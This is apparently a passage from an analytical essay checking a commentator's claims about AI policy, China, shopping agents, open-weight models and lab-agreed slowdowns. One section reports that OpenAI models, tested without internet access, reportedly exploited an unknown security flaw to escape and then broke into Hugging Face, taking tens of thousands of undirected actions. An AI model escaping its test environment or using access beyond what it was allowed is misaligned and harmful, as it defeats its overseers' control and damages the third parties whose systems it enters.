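He also admires Japan and Singapore, where he says people can walk home at night and let their children play in the street because nobody tolerates antisocial behaviour. He told Digital Disruption that Japan warns people who show signs of psychopathy and puts them in an institution if they cross a line. By his count, 200 in every 100,000 people live in institutions in Japan, compared with two in every 100,000 in the United States.

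The Japanese number is plausible, since the country has unusually many psychiatric beds. But many of the patients are elderly or have had schizophrenia for decades, and Japan has no general scheme for warning and then confining psychopaths. The American number is much too low, because state psychiatric hospitals alone have about 11 beds per 100,000 people. Kass also left out prisons. The United States imprisons about 540 people per 100,000 and Japan about 33, so it's hard to argue that Japan is safer because Americans are reluctant to lock people up.

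Nielson asked whether this might turn into a "hellscape" for particular groups if the people making the decisions were biased. Kass replied that explainable machines would help but would not save people who looked guilty because of bad luck or circumstantial evidence. He called that bad but said it was "a price that I would be willing to pay" to get all the bad actors out of society.

The harm to innocent people depends on how rare the bad actors are. If a test for dangerous people is right 95 per cent of the time and 9 per cent of people are dangerous, about a third of those it picks out will be harmless. If only one person in 10,000 is dangerous, the same test will pick out more than 500 harmless people for every dangerous one. Courts that wait for a crime avoid the worst of this problem, but Kass didn't mention that when they convict someone of a crime another person committed, the real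 offender remains free.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

Kass's approach to punishment assumes that somebody chose to do wrong. In mid-July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took tens of thousands of actions with no person directing them, as Cody (2026) recounts in *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese*. According to the letter from Casar and colleagues, OpenAI had been testing one of the models without internet access, and the model reportedly used an unknown security flaw to get out.

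No prison sentence would have deterred the models. The interviews in which Kass called for harsh punishment all came before the break-in, so he may have changed his mind since. But he had said little about accidents of this kind, and the developer responsible was very different from a low-resource bad actor.

Lawyers and executives disagree about how to respond. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to change it. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

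Civil law offers one way to hold a company liable, because a court can find that it was careless without finding that anyone meant to hack. Kass's preference for pursuing users over developers wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI here, since it was running the models itself. But a review before release would have come too late, because the break-in happened during testing and at least one of the models was not yet on sale.

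### Why he prefers local government

Nearly everything Kass asks for here would need a state or national government, and he has very little faith in national ones. He told Digital Disruption that the federal government was "laughably ineffective" and that even the states had become too big to do much. He thinks local governments can use AI to improve services, test policies before adopting them and automate the offices that issue building permits. In 2026 he told Jorgenson that people should treat good local politicians as heroes and vote out the bad ones, because local politicians have far more control over daily life. He isn't sure he would want a more effective federal government, since every new president could then upend people's lives.

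This makes sense for parks, schools and permits, but less sense for AI itself, as one of his own stories shows. After a talk, a man from Abilene, Texas, complained to him about a data centre there. The man said that it had hired nobody from the town, that Abilene got none of the tax revenue because of how the county lines ran, and that electricity had gone up 30 per cent. Kass agreed that this was wrong and told him to call his congressman and his governor.

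Local government is also the source of much of the resistance to building. Kass blamed Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer for the housing shortage on Young and Profiting, but cities and counties write most American zoning rules. He may get to test his theory, because he told Jorgenson that he plans to run for mayor of Santa Barbara in five years. He would then need votes from homeowners who, by his own account, don't really want their houses to become cheaper.

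## How Kass sees competition between nations and companies

In the early 2024 Business Insider interview, Kass said that an aligned AGI would benefit the whole species, so "good actors" should build it and share it with the world. He said international coalitions would set standards and reveal who was building it for a single state or for themselves. He gave nuclear agreements as the precedent.

### Sharing the technology or winning the race

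The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, comes closest to what he described. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to admit inspectors, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. It has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today.

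Nuclear inspections work because uranium and plutonium are hard to make and easy to weigh. Ordinary reactor fuel also isn't enriched enough for a bomb, so a country can share it without handing over weapons material. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone can copy, and a model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison. Counting chips would be easier for inspectors than tracking models, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and very few companies make them.

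Kass also uses nuclear power as his main warning about policy that stifles a useful technology. His two uses of the nuclear comparison are compatible, because a treaty against bombs didn't stop anyone from building power stations. But governments haven't agreed which parts of AI are dangerous like the bombs and which are useful like the power stations.

Existing coalitions are weak. The United States, Britain, Japan and several other governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to work on testing methods, but it can't inspect anyone and China didn't join.

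David Sacks sees AI as a race. In June he warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead by over-regulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). When the Chinese company Moonshot launched a powerful model called Kimi K3 in July, he said, "This is how you lose the AI race." He again blamed American regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*).

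Kass and Sacks both dislike over-regulation, but Kass worries that patients will wait too long for a cure, while Sacks worries about which country will win the race. A Chinese cure would help Kass's patients just as much. Sacks's argument is strongest against rules that only one country adopts. If China accepted the same limit and others could verify its compliance, neither country would fall behind because of it, so someone who takes the race seriously has a good reason to want the standards Kass described.

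### Three ways of governing AI

By 2026 Kass was comparing countries more than he was asking them to cooperate. He told Young and Profiting that there are three models for governing AI:

- Europe regulates first and works out the consequences later.
- The United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore let companies build and deal with problems as they arise.
- China lets developers build freely but manages what he calls "ingestion", the spread of the technology into schools, hospitals and daily life.

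Kass puts South Korea in the wrong group. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, some months before the interview, is a European kind of law with very light penalties. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and they have extra duties when AI affects things like loans, hiring and medical care. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations must also manage the risks of those models. The maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Japan and Singapore fit Kass's description better, since Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties and Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

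Kass also said that the Korean and Taiwanese stock markets had doubled in six months, apparently as evidence that countries gain by building first. But those markets depend heavily on Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which make chips for data centres worldwide. Those companies' share prices reflect demand for chips more than how South Korea or Taiwan regulates AI.

The United States regulates AI lightly at the national level, but the states have been passing their own laws. These include the disclosure laws for large developers and an Illinois law that has barred AI from providing therapy since August 2025. The Illinois law restricts how people use AI models but doesn't regulate the developers, and Kass would presumably call this illegal automation.

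Kass's description of China is half right. Chinese labs can do research with few restrictions, but since August 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that the authorities want refused. Kass expected Congress to want a review before release, and China already has one, though it is partly a test of political obedience. China is stricter here than the EU, whose AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general chatbot.

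### What Kass admires in China

Kass said he was about to make his tenth trip to China in four years. He credits the Communist Party with making sure ordinary people benefit from technology, and thinks this is why 80 per cent of Chinese people expect AI to improve their lives. His figure is plausible, since 83 per cent of Chinese respondents in a 2024 Ipsos poll thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. However, the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole.

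Several of his examples are less accurate:

| What Kass said | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| China has built 45,000 miles of high-speed rail | It had about 31,000 miles (50,000 kilometres) at the end of 2025, so he may have mixed up the units |
| China has three times the electrical capacity of the United States | This is about right, but China generates only a little more than twice as much electricity, because so much of its capacity is wind and solar |
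| President Xi made private tutoring illegal ten years ago | In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core subjects for children up to about 15 |
| Hospital managers must make their hospitals better, faster and cheaper every year or lose their jobs | Since 2019 the government has scored large public hospitals on 55 measures, and officials consider the results when they choose hospital leaders |

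He exaggerates, but China is trying to spread AI quickly. In August 2025 its government aimed for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

Kass said that China was using AI to give every child the private tutor that only rich families could once afford. Chinese schools are moving more cautiously than he suggested. Beijing's schools must teach at least eight hours of AI a year, but those lessons are mostly about AI rather than tutoring by it. In 2025 the education ministry told primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended chatbots on their own.

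Kass would like American hospital managers to face the same pressure, and said "It would be pretty amazing if we did something similar." So he is comfortable with governments steering technology, even with a mandate that forces a hospital to adopt something useful, but he objects when they steer it away from people. Mandates can also go wrong. Kass praised China for building so many homes, and mentioned only that it had "a population problem". The building boom left millions of flats empty and helped bring down the developer Evergrande, which a Hong Kong court ordered into liquidation in January 2024.

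He also praised Chinese social media for keeping out violence, pornography and gambling. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, limits children under 14 to 40 minutes a day. He then said he wanted to be careful about praising how China treats its people, and added, "I love living in the United States." This reservation matters more for social media than for fast trains, which Japan and France built without a ruling party that controls the press. China's clean social media is harder to copy because the censors who remove gambling also remove criticism of the party.

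Kass thinks China is content to trail the best American models. He says the Communist Party has told developers to make cheap open models because "We're okay not building the frontier." A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* disagreed, saying China wants to keep pace with American models while making AI cheaper and spreading it widely. The Chinese company Moonshot appears to be competing for the lead. According to *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026), its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and took first place on a coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

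A shortage of chips explains the gap better. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

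### No common North Star

Kass told McKinsey that alignment has no "North Star", because "Alignment to one is misalignment to another", whether the difference is religious, cultural or geopolitical. This is the strongest objection to his own 2024 proposal. He expects AIs with different alignments to compete with each other, and called that an obvious risk.

Governments are already proving him right. China wants chatbots to uphold socialist values, and President Trump signed an order in July 2025 telling federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he called "woke" ideology. A developer who wanted to satisfy both governments would have to stop the model from discussing a lot of history and politics.

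If people can't agree on values, nobody can build an AGI aligned with the whole species. Better alignment won't settle the disagreement, because an AI that faithfully serves one army is still a danger to the other side. Kass told Young and Profiting that autonomous warfare was "definitely a discussion worth having", but his three models of governance don't cover it.

Common standards could still work if they covered dangers that every government fears. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons despite disagreeing about nearly everything. Presidents Biden and Xi reached a smaller agreement in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments could make similar agreements about some of the risks that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tested, such as biological weapons and loss of human control. But racing makes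 such agreements harder to reach. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* warned that an American ban on Chinese models could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

### One company that buys everything

Kass thinks people talk too much about AI killing everyone and too little about "a world in which one company makes all of our purchase decisions". The company would do this through an agent, a program that can carry out tasks across websites and applications, which Kass describes as "a Siri that works".

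Kass expects people to be glad to hand over their shopping. While researching his book, he watched about 20 people shop at an expensive grocery store in Santa Barbara and asked why they had chosen their water, toothpaste and tortilla chips. About 80 per cent said the product was their favourite but had never tried another. The store stocked more than 85 kinds of water. The sample was small and limited to wealthy Californians, but most people probably don't want to compare that many waters.

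Kass gives Google as an example of a company that could take over these choices. He said it had already controlled most of the internet for 25 years without having to explain how its algorithm worked, and that many people would be delighted if it offered to buy their clothes and plan their days. Here the danger is that people adopt a technology too readily, the reverse of his usual complaint.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* raises the same concern about Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are building agents into products that people already use. Unlike an estate agent, who has a legal duty to serve the client, a shopping agent may belong to a company that earns more when the customer buys the wrong thing.

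Kass's remedy is an open internet protocol, a shared set of technical rules, to which "everyone brings their own agent". The agent would answer only to its user and never sell the user's data. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, 2025) want much the same thing but think it will also take market regulation and public access to computing power and to AI models that the big platforms don't own.

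They are probably right that a protocol isn't enough, and Google itself is the best evidence. The web runs on open protocols and anyone can start a search engine, but Google still dominated search, partly because it paid Apple and others to make it the default. It spent $26 billion on such deals in 2021, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had broken antitrust law. Similarly, most people would probably use whichever agent came with their phone.

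A user's own agent also needs access to the services where people shop and keep their data. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for customers. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that services such as Gmail and Facebook should have to let authorised AI applications read a user's data when the user permits it. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) are more hopeful that the technology will solve the problem, since an agent can use a website made for people and translate between data formats by itself. That makes it much cheaper to connect services whose owners won't cooperate, but it doesn't help if a court bars the agent.

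Companies have already published several open protocols. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes one for connecting agents to tools, another for communication between agents, and a third for payments. Under the payment protocol, a customer digitally signs a statement of what the agent may do, such as fill a cart or complete a purchase, and can revoke it later. The signature proves that the customer allowed a purchase, but not that the agent picked the best product. AEI advises governments not to endorse any one protocol yet, because nobody knows which will work best. Governments could follow that advice and still require agents to put their users first.

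### Cheap models and personal machines

Kass also thinks cheap AI will weaken monopolies by itself. When people tell him that data centre owners will decide which models everyone uses, he answers that he can run Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, on his Mac Studio, a desktop computer. He told SuperDataScience that "a monolithic power" would have little control over AI's spread, because access would depend only on energy and "a pretty inexpensive chip". The host, Jon Krohn, said that a given level of AI capability cost about one two-hundredth of what it had two years earlier.

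The Mac Studio is a poor example. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. The largest Mac Studio at the time had 512 gigabytes of memory and cost around $10,000, so Kass would have needed to compress the model further to run it comfortably. Kimi K3 would take up about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits. Small models that fit on a laptop keep improving, but the best open models are becoming too large for personal computers.

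His broader point holds even if not everyone owns such a machine. K2 and K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so many companies can host the same model and compete on price. A Fortune (2026) commentary argued that open models threaten the "huge premium" the leading labs charge. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and other labs changed their stance on open models after DeepSeek launched its R1 model. Sam Altman said in The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* that Chinese competition had influenced OpenAI's decision to release open weights.

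The gap between open and closed models is now small. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The full gap is larger because closed labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. A three-month lag hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax return, and no lab can charge much for what a rival will soon give away. But even a short lead can be decisive in cyberattacks or AI research.

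Open weights also do less to spread the power to make new models. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, points out that Chinese companies dominate open models. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, people could keep the ones they had downloaded, but they would depend on a handful of other companies for anything better.

Kass wrongly told SuperDataScience that the Church outlawed the printing press for a couple of hundred years. The Church was an early customer, and Gutenberg printed indulgences for it. The actual history should still encourage Kass, because cheap, widely distributed copies did weaken a central authority. By 1500 more than 200 European towns had presses, and when the Church later tried to ban particular books, printers in the next state could often print them anyway.

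Open-weight models can also help bad actors with few resources, as Kass admitted almost immediately when he said psychopaths would be able to do more as well. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap between open-weight and the best closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Defenders have roughly that long to fix weaknesses that the best closed models can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too.

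### Limits agreed between labs

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI lab endorsed a coordinated slowdown. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that President Trump was unimpressed and said "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks told the labs to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

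On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

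Kass gave the interviews discussed here months before this proposal. The proposal resembles the shared standards he wanted in 2024, except that the companies would set them for themselves.

That also makes it legally risky. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, because customers may pay the same for something worse. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers brought a similar case against the AI companies on 18 September over the executives' public support for slowing down.

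Dario Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. But neither a law nor an agreement among American labs would bind Moonshot, which could reach the same limit a few months later and continue past it.
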